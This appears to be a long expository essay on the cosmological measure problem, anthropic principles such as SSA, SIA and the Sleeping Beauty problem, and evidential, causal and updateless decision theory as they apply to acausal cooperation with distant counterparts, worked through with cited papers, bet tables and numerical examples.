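A global time cutoff counts events across all the islands together. You start with a finite patch of inflating space, follow it forward, and count everything that happens in it before some cutoff time. If A happens three times as often as B before the cutoff, and the ratio stays at three as you move the cutoff later, then A is three times as probable. The result shouldn't depend on the starting patch, but it depends enormously on which clock you use to set the cutoff, and relativity doesn't supply a single correct clock for the whole universe.

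The obvious choice is proper time, the time shown by a clock carried along each path. The fastest inflation may multiply the volume of space in about 10^−38 seconds, so new islands form so quickly that, at any cutoff, young ones vastly outnumber those even slightly older. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability crisis in early universe cosmology*, calls this the youngness paradox. Observers in a universe 13 billion years old should vastly outnumber those in one 13.7 billion years old, so we should expect to find ourselves in a universe barely old enough to contain us.

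A younger universe is also hotter. Guth and Vanchurin cite Tegmark's calculation that under this measure the probability of observing background radiation colder than 3 kelvin is about one in 10^(10^56). The radiation we observe is about 2.7 kelvin, so physicists have rejected the measure.

If two civilisations faced the same decision and one reached it a second sooner after its local big bang, this way of counting would give the faster one about e^(10^38) times as much weight. Nearly everyone you could cooperate with acausally would then belong to the fastest civilisations physically possible.

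A milder version, the scale-factor cutoff, uses a clock that advances according to how much the surrounding space has expanded. Its bias towards youth builds up over billions of years instead of tiny fractions of a second, so it fits what we observe much better. But nobody has found a physical reason why this clock should determine probabilities. Tegmark also questions the common practice among cosmologists of giving more weight to regions that have expanded more. Twice infinity is still infinity, so an infinite universe that doubles in size hasn't become larger in any objective sense.

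### Following one observer

Local measures don't require choosing a universal clock, because they count only what lies near one path through spacetime. One version counts what lies in the "causal diamond", the set of events that could receive a signal from the start of the path and send one to its end. If the path has finite length, the diamond contains finitely many observers, so you can count them without taking a limit.

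Different paths pass through different surroundings, so the causal diamond needs a separate assumption about how likely each starting point is, as Smeenk explains. Under a global cutoff, by contrast, the long-run proportions hardly depend on how things began. The causal diamond is also awkward for acausal trade. If you used it to count everyone who exists, it would leave out everyone beyond causal reach, and those are the people the argument is about. It can still help if you average over many possible paths and use the result only for relative frequencies.

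The two approaches overlap. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, reviews proofs that several measures are equivalent, including some global and local ones, and reports that observations have ruled out several others. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) applies four measures to a simple model that can be adjusted from eternal to non-eternal inflation, and argues that the measure problem can appear even in a finite universe.

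### Boltzmann brains

The youngness paradox arises from giving too much weight to early times, but *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) describes a different problem that arises from giving too much weight to late times. Long after the stars have burned out and the black holes have evaporated, accelerating expansion leaves empty space at a temperature slightly above absolute zero. Random fluctuations then occasionally produce complicated objects. Very rarely, one of these is what physicists call a Boltzmann brain, a brain with a full set of false memories that disappears almost immediately.

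Boltzmann brains, observers that form by random fluctuation, are extremely rare, but the empty era in which they form never ends. About 120 billion people have lived so far, while the number of Boltzmann brains in our island's future may be infinite. If you count observers over the whole history of an island, as pocket-based measures do, almost everyone with your present experiences is a Boltzmann brain. That conclusion would undermine itself, because your memories of the evidence for the cosmology would then be false. Physicists therefore usually count it against a measure if it gives Boltzmann brains most of the weight.

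*Realism about the external world* (2026) argues that counting alone doesn't determine how confident you should be that you are an ordinary observer, because even a complete physical description of the universe, seen from outside, wouldn't determine it.

Boltzmann brains may be a less serious problem for acausal cooperation than for cosmology. A brain that vanishes in a moment can't carry out its decision, make any sacrifice or receive any help. If you are one, your choice makes no difference, so you may as well choose on the assumption that you aren't. You can then leave Boltzmann brains out when you weigh your counterparts against each other, even if most of your counterparts are Boltzmann brains.

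### Weighting by simplicity

You can also drop the requirement that everyone counts equally. In a simplicity-based measure, a situation's weight depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight typically halves with each extra binary digit in the program. Infinitely many situations can then have a finite total weight, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to one.

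*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses weights like these to answer the Boltzmann brain problem. It argues that without a preference for simple hypotheses, you would have to conclude that you were probably a Boltzmann brain even if the universe contained none, but that with this preference you can regard yourself as an ordinary observer even in a universe full of them. This is because an orderly past that continues into an orderly future has a shorter description than a random jumble that happens to resemble an orderly past. On this view, the number of Boltzmann brains in a cosmological model is no reason to reject the model.

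These weights are arbitrary in their own way, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change the relative weights of two situations by a large factor. Places that take longer to specify also get less weight, so two people with identical lives may count very differently just because of where they are. People who think a counterpart's location shouldn't affect how much they count will find that hard to accept.

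### A fair coin that stops being fair

Global cutoffs have another odd consequence, even with a reasonable clock. Guth and Vanchurin describe an experiment in which a fair coin toss decides which of two people naps for one minute and which naps for one hour. Neither sees the result or can tell on waking how long they slept. Suppose people all over the universe are doing this experiment, and let *Z* be the factor by which the universe grows in the 59 minutes between the two alarms.

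Applying the cutoff means counting awakenings, which makes it more likely that you woke from the short nap than the long one, even though the obvious probability is one half. If *Z* = 9 and 900 experiments began at least a minute before the cutoff, exponential growth means that only 100 of them began at least an hour before it. So 900 people have woken from short naps and only 100 from long ones, and the probability of a short nap is 90%. In general, it is *Z*/(*Z* + 1). Moving the cutoff later increases both numbers in the same proportion, so the bias remains.

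If you fall asleep again and both sleepers next wake just over an hour after the toss, there will be 100 awakenings of each kind before the cutoff. The probability then returns to one half, even though you have learned nothing about the coin.

The bets that break even change in the same way:

| When the bet is settled | Bets settled before the cutoff, short nap to long nap | Break-even odds on the short nap |
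|---|---|---|
| At the coin toss | Equal numbers | 1 to 1 |
| When the sleeper first wakes | 900 to 100 | 9 to 1 |
| Just over an hour after the toss | 100 to 100 | 1 to 1 |

If you use this measure and the bet pays out when you wake, you should be willing to risk $9 to win $1 on a fair coin. Across the whole sample, 900 people win $1 and 100 lose $9, so the bettors break even as a group. But if you make the same bet every day, you will win only about half the time, so you will lose an average of $4 a day.

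Guth and Vanchurin reconcile the two calculations by noting that the losses come 59 minutes later than the wins. If you could invest money at an interest rate equal to the universe's growth rate, $1 won after a minute would become $9 by the end of the hour, and the bet would be fair for you too. Without such an investment, someone who needs money for rent at the end of the hour can use the cutoff and still turn the bet down, so break-even odds under the measure don't determine what anyone should want.

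The effect also seems to let you choose what kind of universe you live in. Suppose physicists are about to measure a particle's mass, and you ask a friend to wake you after a minute if you like the answer and after an hour if you don't. When you wake, the cutoff makes the answer you like more probable. But at any time after the first hour, while you are still alive in both cases, the two answers are equally likely. Your plan changes how much of the first hour you spend awake, and the measure gives that hour too much weight because so many copies of you are still in it.

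With the scale-factor clock, *Z* would differ from one by only about one part in 10^14, too little for anyone to notice. The paradox is about whether the rule makes sense. Bousso, Freivogel, Leichenauer and Rosenhaus concluded that it does only if time ends at the cutoff. Waking up would then be evidence that you had taken the short nap, because time is less likely to end during a short nap than during a long one. Guth and Vanchurin reply that the cutoff is only a device for taking a limit. Half of the whole numbers up to any limit *N* are too big to double without exceeding *N*, but nobody concludes that the numbers run out. They show that the rule is consistent but don't claim that it is correct.

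### Olum's cards

Olum thinks consistency in this sense isn't enough, and proposes two axioms for any acceptable measure. The first is that your probabilities shouldn't change between two times if you learn nothing new and you were certain to exist at both times or at neither. This allows your probabilities to change when you might die or be duplicated. The second is that observers who are together in indistinguishable situations should agree about the chance of any event they can all observe.

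He then describes a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. In each group, one person has a blue card in their pocket and two have red cards, but they haven't looked. The three can talk to each other, and they know that exactly one of them has the blue card. By the second axiom, each must assign a probability of one third to having it.

The machine then separates them and pairs the two red-card holders from hour *N* with the blue-card holders from hours 2*N* − 1 and 2*N*. Everyone gets a partner, and every pair contains exactly one blue card. Many red-card holders have to wait for a partner who doesn't exist yet, so the machine slows time in their rooms until both partners' clocks show the same time. When the doors open, the second axiom requires each person to give one half as the probability of having the blue card. But they all knew this would happen, and nobody has died,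 been copied or learned anything. The first axiom therefore requires them to keep saying one third, so no measure can satisfy both axioms.

The trick wouldn't work with a finite number of people, because the blue cards would run out. It rearranges people in the same way as the earlier example rearranged the list of whole numbers. Simplicity-based weights don't avoid this problem. If each person keeps the same weight for life, the probability of having a blue card stays the same when the doors open, so it must violate the second axiom either before or after they open.

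Guth and Vanchurin can reply by giving up the first axiom. Olum answers with a thought experiment in which you are outside your house at noon and know that exactly one of its two doors is unlocked. Your measure makes you 99% sure it is the front door, but you know that at ten seconds past noon you will become 99% sure it is the back door, although nobody will touch the locks. At one second past noon a tiger appears, and you are ten seconds' run from either door. If you run to the front door, you will be nearly sure it is locked by the time you arrive, but running to the back door means choosing the one you now think is locked.

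The tiger example is a serious objection to using a measure to make decisions, because it shows that you could make a plan knowing that you would soon disagree with it for no reason. The proof is less decisive for real cosmology. Olum concedes that some pocket-based measures satisfy both axioms in certain models of eternal inflation, although they have the problems with early ripples and Boltzmann brains, and they fail if islands collide. A finite universe would easily satisfy the axioms, but he doesn't conclude that the universe must be finite, because an infinite universe could exist even if we don't know how to assign probabilities in it.

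### Doing without probabilities

Norton proposes to stop looking for probabilities across the islands. Physicists on both sides of the debate assume that eternal inflation must either supply probabilities or make no predictions. Norton thinks that whether probabilities apply to a system is a factual question, and that they don't apply to this one.

Suppose you have no idea which of infinitely many islands is yours. If someone numbers the islands and then shuffles the numbers, your judgements shouldn't change. So any two groups of islands must have the same chance of containing yours if some reshuffling turns one group into the other. Any group of three islands therefore has the same chance as any other group of three. But the even-numbered islands also have the same chance as the islands numbered in multiples of a thousand, because each group is infinite and leaves out infinitely many islands.

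The chances then work as they do in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Your island is unlikely to belong to a particular finite group, likely to belong to a group that leaves out only finitely many islands, and "as likely as not" to belong to any other infinite group. "As likely as not" doesn't mean 50%, because a group and a much smaller part of it can both be "as likely as not". Repeating the lottery doesn't produce stable frequencies either. If you draw one ticket from each of a thousand such lotteries, getting no even numbers is as likely as getting exactly five hundred.

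If Norton's argument applied to counterparts, it would be meaningless to say that most of them cooperate, unless all but finitely many do. An expected benefit would also be impossible to calculate. Norton is right that ignorance doesn't automatically provide probabilities. But his reshuffling discards all information about where things are, and within one uniform island that information makes it reasonable to count in growing spheres. His argument is strongest for separate islands, which have no natural order.

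### Where cosmologists stand

In 2005 Tegmark was hopeful about the measure problem, because statistical mechanics and quantum physics had also had early trouble with how to compute probabilities. In 2026 Janssen still describes the problem as unsolved. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports that different ways of dividing spacetime into moments can give different answers, and that no natural measure is generally accepted. Shimon argues that the problem weakens inflation's predictive power. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) is subtitled "A Solution to the Measure Problem", but its solution has not ended the disagreement.

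Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, show how the choice of weighting can affect whether a theory fits our observations. They studied models of inflation that would produce small black holes soon after the big bang, and found that typical ones inflate eternally. Most of the places where inflation ends would then be much lumpier on large scales than the universe we see. This counts against the models if places are weighted by volume, but not otherwise, because the models also produce smooth regions like ours. However, physicists often use the same volume weighting to explain why inflation was likely to start, so rejecting it would undermine that explanation. Tomberg and Dimopoulos are more optimistic than Norton or Olum about the general problem, and say that most approaches lead to similar conclusions even though nobody has fully solved it.

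Measures also cause trouble when cosmologists compare possible universes instead of places within one universe. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) contrasts two calculations of how probable inflation was. Supporters of inflation got a probability extremely close to 1, and sceptics got 1 in 10^85. Smeenk traces this disagreement to whether you apply the measure at a time before or after inflation.

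Some physicists hope to avoid the measure problem. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the usual case for eternal inflation confuses quantum uncertainty with real random fluctuations, and that inflation may not be eternal. That would remove this version of the problem, but also one of the main reasons to think that space is infinite. Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, derive probabilities for a closed universe from the limited data available to observers inside it, but they don't provide a way to compare the islands of eternal inflation.

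### How the measure can change the best choice

To estimate what you would gain by cooperating with distant agents, you add up the contributions of the different kinds of counterpart and subtract what you would lose by cooperating. You calculate each kind's contribution by multiplying its share of the total weight, which the measure provides, by how much your cooperating raises the probability that its members cooperate, and by how much their cooperation is worth to you.

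Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that there are two kinds of counterpart. Your cooperating raises the probability of cooperation by 60 percentage points among close counterparts, and by 5 points among loose ones. It would be worth 10 units to you if they all cooperated, and cooperating costs you 3 units. If *w* is the close counterparts' share of the weight, the expected benefit is

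10 × (0.60*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)).

Now suppose the close counterparts live on even-numbered planets and the loose ones on odd-numbered planets. If you count the planets in the usual order, *w* is one half and the expected benefit is 3.25 units, so you should cooperate. If you count two odd-numbered planets for every even-numbered one, *w* is one third and the expected benefit is about 2.33 units, so you should defect. The planets, people and correlations are the same in both cases.

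The choice of measure doesn't always matter. In this example, the expected benefit is between 0.5 and 6 units whatever the weights are. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile under every measure if you give up less than 0.5 units to do it, and under no measure if you give up more than 6. Even someone who accepts Norton's view could make those decisions. The measure matters when the amount you give up is between those limits, and that range is wider when your counterparts vary more in how closely they resemble you.

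Physicists design measures to predict what observers will see, not to decide how much each observer matters. Guth and Vanchurin note that the later years of your life contribute little to averages under a global cutoff, but that you can still value them as much as you like. Similarly, you could use a cutoff to make predictions in cosmology without giving distant people less weight just because their civilisation developed slowly. You would then need another way to compare infinite groups of people, and physics wouldn't determine which one to use.

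You can avoid much of the difficulty by considering only counterparts in your own island universe. If conditions there are uniform enough, the proportions settle to stable values as you count within larger and larger spheres. The branches of the many-worlds interpretation also have weights, because quantum theory assigns a probability to each outcome. However, Tegmark notes that physicists have long debated how to justify treating those numbers as probabilities when every outcome happens.

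## Is our own existence evidence that there are many counterparts?

You can use a measure to weigh the counterparts in a given universe, but neither the measure nor physics settles whether your universe has any. Some philosophers think your own existence is strong evidence that it does, because a universe with more observers had more chances to contain you.

Philosophers usually argue about this question through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

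"Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new when she wakes. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because her current awakening could be any of three that feel the same, and only one of them follows heads.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) treats each answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem as a case of a general principle. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) makes Beauty a halfer. Under SSA, you keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, and within each world you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who exist there. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes her a thirder, because you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist.

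The blog post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* states the principles in a form that works for whole universes. Let P(w) be the ordinary probability of world w, N(w) the number of observers in it, and n(w) the number who have exactly your evidence. The weight of each world is then

SIA: P(w) · n(w)

SSA: P(w) · n(w) / N(w)

Suppose two theories of the universe start out equally likely, one implies a trillion times more observers than the other, and the same fraction of observers have your evidence in both. The larger universe is then a trillion times more likely under SIA, while the odds stay even under SSA.

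SSA can also favour small populations. Suppose you know that you are roughly the 60 billionth human and, before considering this, you thought it equally likely that there would be 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. SSA treats you as a random pick from all humans, so your position is 1,000 times more likely in the smaller population. SSA therefore makes early extinction 1,000 times more likely than survival, which is known as the Doomsday Argument. SIA cancels this effect because it favours the larger population by a factor of 1,000, as there are 1,000 times more people you could have been.

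SSA also needs a "reference class", the set of observers counted in N(w), and different classes give different answers. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects that the choice of class expresses no belief about the world, so it shouldn't change your beliefs about when humanity will die out. SIA doesn't have this problem, because N(w) cancels.

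### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two theories above, and a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. Neal points out that the philosopher would still favour the larger universe even if the experiment favoured the smaller one. If such an experiment misleads people one time in a billion, the odds after it would still be 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger universe.

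Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is better than SSA anyway, and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. The smaller problem of Beauty's coin is also disputed. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against the halfers who follow David Lewis, by supposing that Beauty dreams. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 while she is dreaming, and a lower probability once she learns that someone has woken her today.

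Both principles break down if there are infinitely many observers. If you give an infinite universe any chance, SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite by reasoning alone, even though cosmologists can't settle that question with satellites. SIA can fail even if every possible universe is finite. Suppose the probability of a universe with 2 observers is 1/2, with 4 observers 1/4, with 8 observers 1/8, and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers, so every universe gets a weight of 1, and infinitely many equal weights can't be scaled to add up to 1, as probabilities must.

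Neither principle can compare two infinite universes without a measure. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that if space is infinite, infinitely many observers have exactly your experience, whether you live on a planet or are a Boltzmann brain.

### Choosing without asking who you are

Armstrong thinks people are asking the wrong question, and his anthropic decision theory doesn't assign a probability to your being any particular observer. You start with the ordinary probability of each world, as someone outside it would judge it. You then specify what you value, including how much you care about your copies, and work out which agents' decisions are linked with yours, meaning that only some combinations of choices are possible. Finally, you choose the option with the best expected result, given that the linked agents choose accordingly.

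Armstrong argues that if Beauty could commit on Sunday to how her later selves would bet, she would choose the policy that looked best on Sunday, so she should follow that policy when she wakes. He adds that it shouldn't matter whether there really was a Sunday. If a machine created people in the middle of the experiment, they would face the same choices with the same consequences, so they should choose the same way.

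In that version, the machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, all in identical rooms. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and we want to know the most they should pay for it. They are identical, so they will all buy or all refuse. If the price is £x, each buyer loses £x after heads and gains £(1 − x) after tails.

| What each person cares about | Expected value of buying | Break-even price |
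|---|---|---|
| The total gain of everyone created | ½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x | 67p |
| The average gain of everyone created | ½ · (1 − x) − ½ · x | 50p |
| Their own gain, where "I" means whoever exists after heads | ½ · (1 − x) − ½ · x | 50p |
| Their own gain, where "I" means one particular body | ½ · (1 − x) − ¼ · x | 67p |

The last row has a quarter because, after heads, there is only a one-in-two chance that the machine made that particular body. If it made the other one, this person doesn't care what happens.

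A thirder would pay up to 67p and a halfer up to 50p, but nobody in the table has a view about which person they are. They agree about the coin and differ only in what they care about. The same reasoning applies to the presumptuous philosopher. If a trillion times as many philosophers make the bet in the larger universe and they care about everyone's total winnings, they should accept odds of a trillion to one, because a winning bet there is paid to a trillion times as many people. Selfish philosophers of the kind in the third row should bet at even odds.

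The result for average values depends on who is counted in the average. Including ten bystanders raises the break-even price from 50p to about 65p, and with a large crowd of bystanders it approaches 67p. Someone who averages over a whole populated universe will therefore bet almost like a thirder on small local experiments. This doesn't hold when the two possibilities are whole universes with different population sizes.

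The theory also covers agents who aren't identical. Armstrong calls a link "self-confirming" if believing in it leads the agents to act in a way that makes it true. Suppose two people care only about the money going to a shared cause, except that each has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. They can still rely on choosing alike if the price is below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices, even if both assume they will choose alike, one might buy because of the colour while the other doesn't, so they can't rely on that assumption. Counterparts with different brains and histories are more like these two people than like identical copies, and Armstrong doesn't work out what to do if a link is only likely.

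He says that his theory can handle infinitely many observers, without requiring a "probability of being me" to exist, if the agents' utilities are bounded or if they have finitely many options. But having finitely many options doesn't help much if every option has infinite value. Bounded utilities do help, but someone who wants to maximise total welfare doesn't have them.

### Counting the copies twice

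In the table, the second person created after tails enters the calculation once, as an extra gain. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) counts that person again. Rachael Briggs devised a pair of bets that exploits this, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates. Here they are with a sweetener of a few cents in each:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
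| Bet offered on Monday | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Same bet offered on Tuesday | (asleep) | +$5.10 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On Sunday, Beauty accepts the first bet, because it is worth 15 cents on average. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on both days and collect $5.10 twice. So she values the second bet at

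⅓ × (−$19.90) + ⅔ × (2 × $5.10) = +$0.17

and accepts it. She has now lost $4.70 whichever way the coin landed. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss.

Beauty accepted the bet because she counted the extra awakening twice, first to raise the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to double the payoff. She would have refused if she had counted it only once. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) values the bet at −$4.85. A thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT) ignores the other day's choice and values it at −$3.23. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies these two pairings, EDT with a form of halfing and CDT with thirding, as the natural alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance.

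You can also go wrong by ignoring the extra awakening. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* discusses another Dutch book, which works only if Beauty is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist, as Lewis was. The paper defends halfing by giving up causal decision theory for this problem.

Double counting can happen without amnesia or a varying number of people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a calculator that is right 99% of the time. You think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and the calculator outputs "true". Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence you would lose about $9 on average, so you should refuse.

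Now suppose the universe is so large that *N* copies of you have consulted such calculators, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* of them have seen the answer you saw. If it is false, only 0.01*N* have. An evidential decision theorist who first updates to 99% and then adds up the linked bets gets

0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 ≈ +$0.88*N*

and accepts a terrible bet. The calculator's reliability has entered twice, once in the 99% and once in the number of copies who saw "true". In a universe full of duplicates, every ordinary inference from evidence has this structure, so anyone who wants to cooperate with distant counterparts on evidential grounds has to deal with it.

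### Repairs

The updateless repair is to choose a policy using the probabilities you had before the evidence came in. For the calculator, that means leaving the statement at 50%:

0.5 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5*N*

so you refuse. Beauty likewise compares policies from Sunday's point of view. Taking both bets loses $4.70 for certain and taking only the first gains 15 cents on average, so she turns the second bet down when she wakes.

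Evidential decision theorists can also become halfers, but this doesn't always protect them. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) constructs a variant in which they lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. It works because Beauty's choice is evidence about what she does at other times when her information is different but symmetrical. Distant counterparts are mostly in that position. They don't see what you see, but their situations may mirror yours closely enough for your choice to be evidence of theirs.

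Causal decision theory (CDT) can favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem if you think you might be a simulation that the predictor is running to find out what you will do. If you think this is 50% likely, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, so CDT favours it by $499,500 (assuming that a simulated you cares what the real you gets). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this idea to partners who merely resemble you. In one of their examples, a woman treats her twin as if the twin ran three simulations of her and followed the majority five times out of six. They prove that if your partner's behaviour varies smoothly with yours, a causal decision theorist who reasons this way can always accept the policy that looks best in advance. The method can fail if a tiny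 change in your probability of cooperating causes a sudden jump in your partner's. It also requires you to believe that you might be part of somebody else's reasoning, which is hard to take literally if they are on another planet and have never heard of you.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that no repair is needed. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet and won't lose. If she can't, then on waking she has reason to think tails is likelier, and how things looked on Sunday no longer matters. The post also argues that your beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory you follow or how selfish you are. A commenter replies with an analogy about mixing purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but you get the wrong colour if you do both.

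The post is right that it would be odd to adjust your beliefs to fit your decision theory, but the updateless agent doesn't have to. She can believe whatever she likes about who she is, as long as she leaves that belief out of the calculation. It is harder to say why she should care about the earlier point of view, since nobody on Earth had a Sunday on which to choose a policy for all their counterparts. If she cares about the copies' total winnings, she has a reason even without such a Sunday, because the copies who follow the double-counted advice about the calculator will, on average, be poorer as a group.

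### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes replacing both SSA and SIA with what he calls full non-indexical conditioning. Under this rule, you update on the fact that somebody in the universe has exactly your evidence, including all your memories, but not on the fact that this person is you.

Updating on the fact that somebody has exactly your memories usually gives the same answers as the self-indication assumption (SIA). Suppose the chance that a given observer has those memories is one in 10^30 (the real figure would be far smaller). The probability that somebody has them is 10^−18 in a universe of 10^12 observers and 10^−6 in a universe of 10^24, so the larger universe becomes a trillion times more likely relative to the smaller one. But the probability can't exceed 1. In universes of 10^40 and 10^52 observers, somebody almost certainly has your memories, so having them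 is no evidence for either universe over the other.

On this view, your existence is evidence that the universe is large enough to contain you. It is evidence for larger universes only up to about the size where exact duplicates of your memories appear. A universe of that size could already contain an enormous number of looser counterparts.

Neal is more cautious. He advises considering the presumptuous philosopher only in universes small enough that probably no one's memories are duplicated, because pushing thought experiments to extremes has produced false paradoxes before. He thinks the philosopher is right if the two theories differ in the density of observers, but that we can't draw a clear conclusion if they differ in the size of the universe.

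He has good reason to leave out the largest universes. In a universe with enough duplicates, somebody has your memories whatever the laws of physics are, if only because all their instruments happened to malfunction. You could then learn nothing about physics from your memories of experiments. The method also has a problem with how beliefs change over time. Suppose it is equally likely that there is one of you or that there are 1,000 copies with identical memories. Everyone then tosses a coin twenty times. Whatever sequence you see, it is about 1,000 times more likely that somebody saw it if there are 1,000 of you. So you know before the first toss that you will soon be almost sure there are many copies, but the method still requires you to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

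The failure to learn harms decisions less than it harms beliefs. The updateless agent with the calculator also stayed at 50%, but she still refused the bad bet because she considered how many copies would have seen the same answer in each case. She can act sensibly in a universe full of duplicates without updating on anything, provided that she cares what happens to all of them.

### What this means for large worlds

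When making a decision, then, you can base the probability of a large world on physics alone and count your counterparts when you add up the consequences. How much extra weight this gives large worlds depends on what you value.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a trillion people reason as you do, and a 90% chance that you are the only one. If you cooperate in the large world, so do the others, and each of you gains 2 units. In the small world you lose 3 units and nobody reciprocates. If you care about the total, the expected result of cooperating is 0.1 × 2 × 10^12 − 0.9 × 3, or about 200 billion units, so you should cooperate even if you think the large world is unlikely. If you care about the average, or about yourself in the sense that gave a price of 50p, the expected result is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.5 units, so you shouldn't cooperate.

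People with average or selfish values of this kind therefore need good physical evidence that counterparts exist, because their own existence isn't evidence of this unless they accept SIA. People with total values hardly need SIA, because large worlds already dominate their decisions. If they add it, they count the trillion twice. In this example, they would then accept a loss of up to about 2 × 10^23 units in the small world for a 2-unit gain in the large one, when they should accept a loss of at most about 2 × 10^11.

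## When is a choice here evidence about choices made far away?

Suppose you have a great many counterparts, and each will either help agents who have different values or refuse. You have no idea what share will help, so you treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and on average you expect half. You also think of yourself as an ordinary member of the group, whose choice is as good a sample of it as anyone else's.

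If you help, you should raise your estimate, because you are more likely to find a helper in a group where most members help. When the share is θ, the chance of picking a helper is also θ, so you multiply the weight of each possible share by θ. The new average is

∫θ² dθ ÷ ∫θ dθ = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If you refuse, you multiply by 1 − θ instead, and the average drops to 1/3. So your choice changes the share you expect by 33 percentage points. If you had known from the start that exactly half your counterparts help, you would still expect half whatever you did.

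The calculation works for other starting beliefs too. If your best guess of the share is *m* and the variance of your estimate is *V*, your choice changes the expected share by *V* ÷ [*m*(1 − *m*)]. The change is 0 if you know the share, and 1 if you are sure that everyone will do the same thing but don't know what.

Each choice you observe makes your own less informative. If you start with the even spread and then see *n* other members choose, your own choice changes the probability that each remaining member cooperates by 1/(*n* + 3). In the donation game with nineteen other players, cooperating was better if it raised each player's probability of cooperating by at least about 13 percentage points. If you have seen no choices, the change is about 33 points, so you cooperate. Once you have seen how five strangers from the same population played, it is 12.5 points, so you defect. If you know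 how Hofstadter's twenty friends answered, and count them as a sample of the people you are playing, it is about 4 points.

Oesterheld writes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power," adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's. In his example, you take a postcard marked C (cooperate) to the post office. The postal worker, who has bet on players' replies for years and is almost always right, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice is now very little evidence about theirs, so you defect. You would also have done better to defect if the prediction had been that everyone else would cooperate. You later find out that all the players heard similar predictions and reacted as you did. Each player benefits from the information, but they all end up poorer than if none of them had received it.

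Updateless players avoid this by settling on a policy before they reach the counter. Oesterheld thinks that people who reject causal decision theory would, if they could, make themselves updateless about everything they learn in future. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) wouldn't do this. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build either a successor that always defects or an updateless one. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind, and that two updateless successors would choose alike. An updateless successor would value cooperating at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, so it would cooperate. But Alice's decision about what to build tells her nothing about Bob's decision or his successor's behaviour, so she sees a cooperative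 successor as a $1 loss and builds the defector. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to benefit the agents it was correlated with when it built the successor.

You can never receive news from beyond the cosmic horizon, which makes distant agents a better case for the argument than neighbours. But if humans are a fair sample of the agents who think about these problems, whatever you know about how humans choose is also information about the share of distant agents who choose a given way.

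### Evidence without influence

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these numbers and agree that, if you help, you should expect more help from your counterparts. She denies that this is a reason to help. You can raise the reading on a thermometer by holding it in your hand, but that won't warm the room. She can also grant that people who act on such evidence often end up richer without changing her mind. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that most people who take only one box when both boxes are transparent leave with $1 million, but still calls their choice irrational because each of them could have had another $1,000.

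Her best examples are medical, like the smoking lesion. Oesterheld discusses one by Yudkowsky, in which a study finds that people who chew gum are far more likely to die of throat abscesses before the age of 50. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people both chew gum and get abscesses:

| | Have the gene | Don't have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

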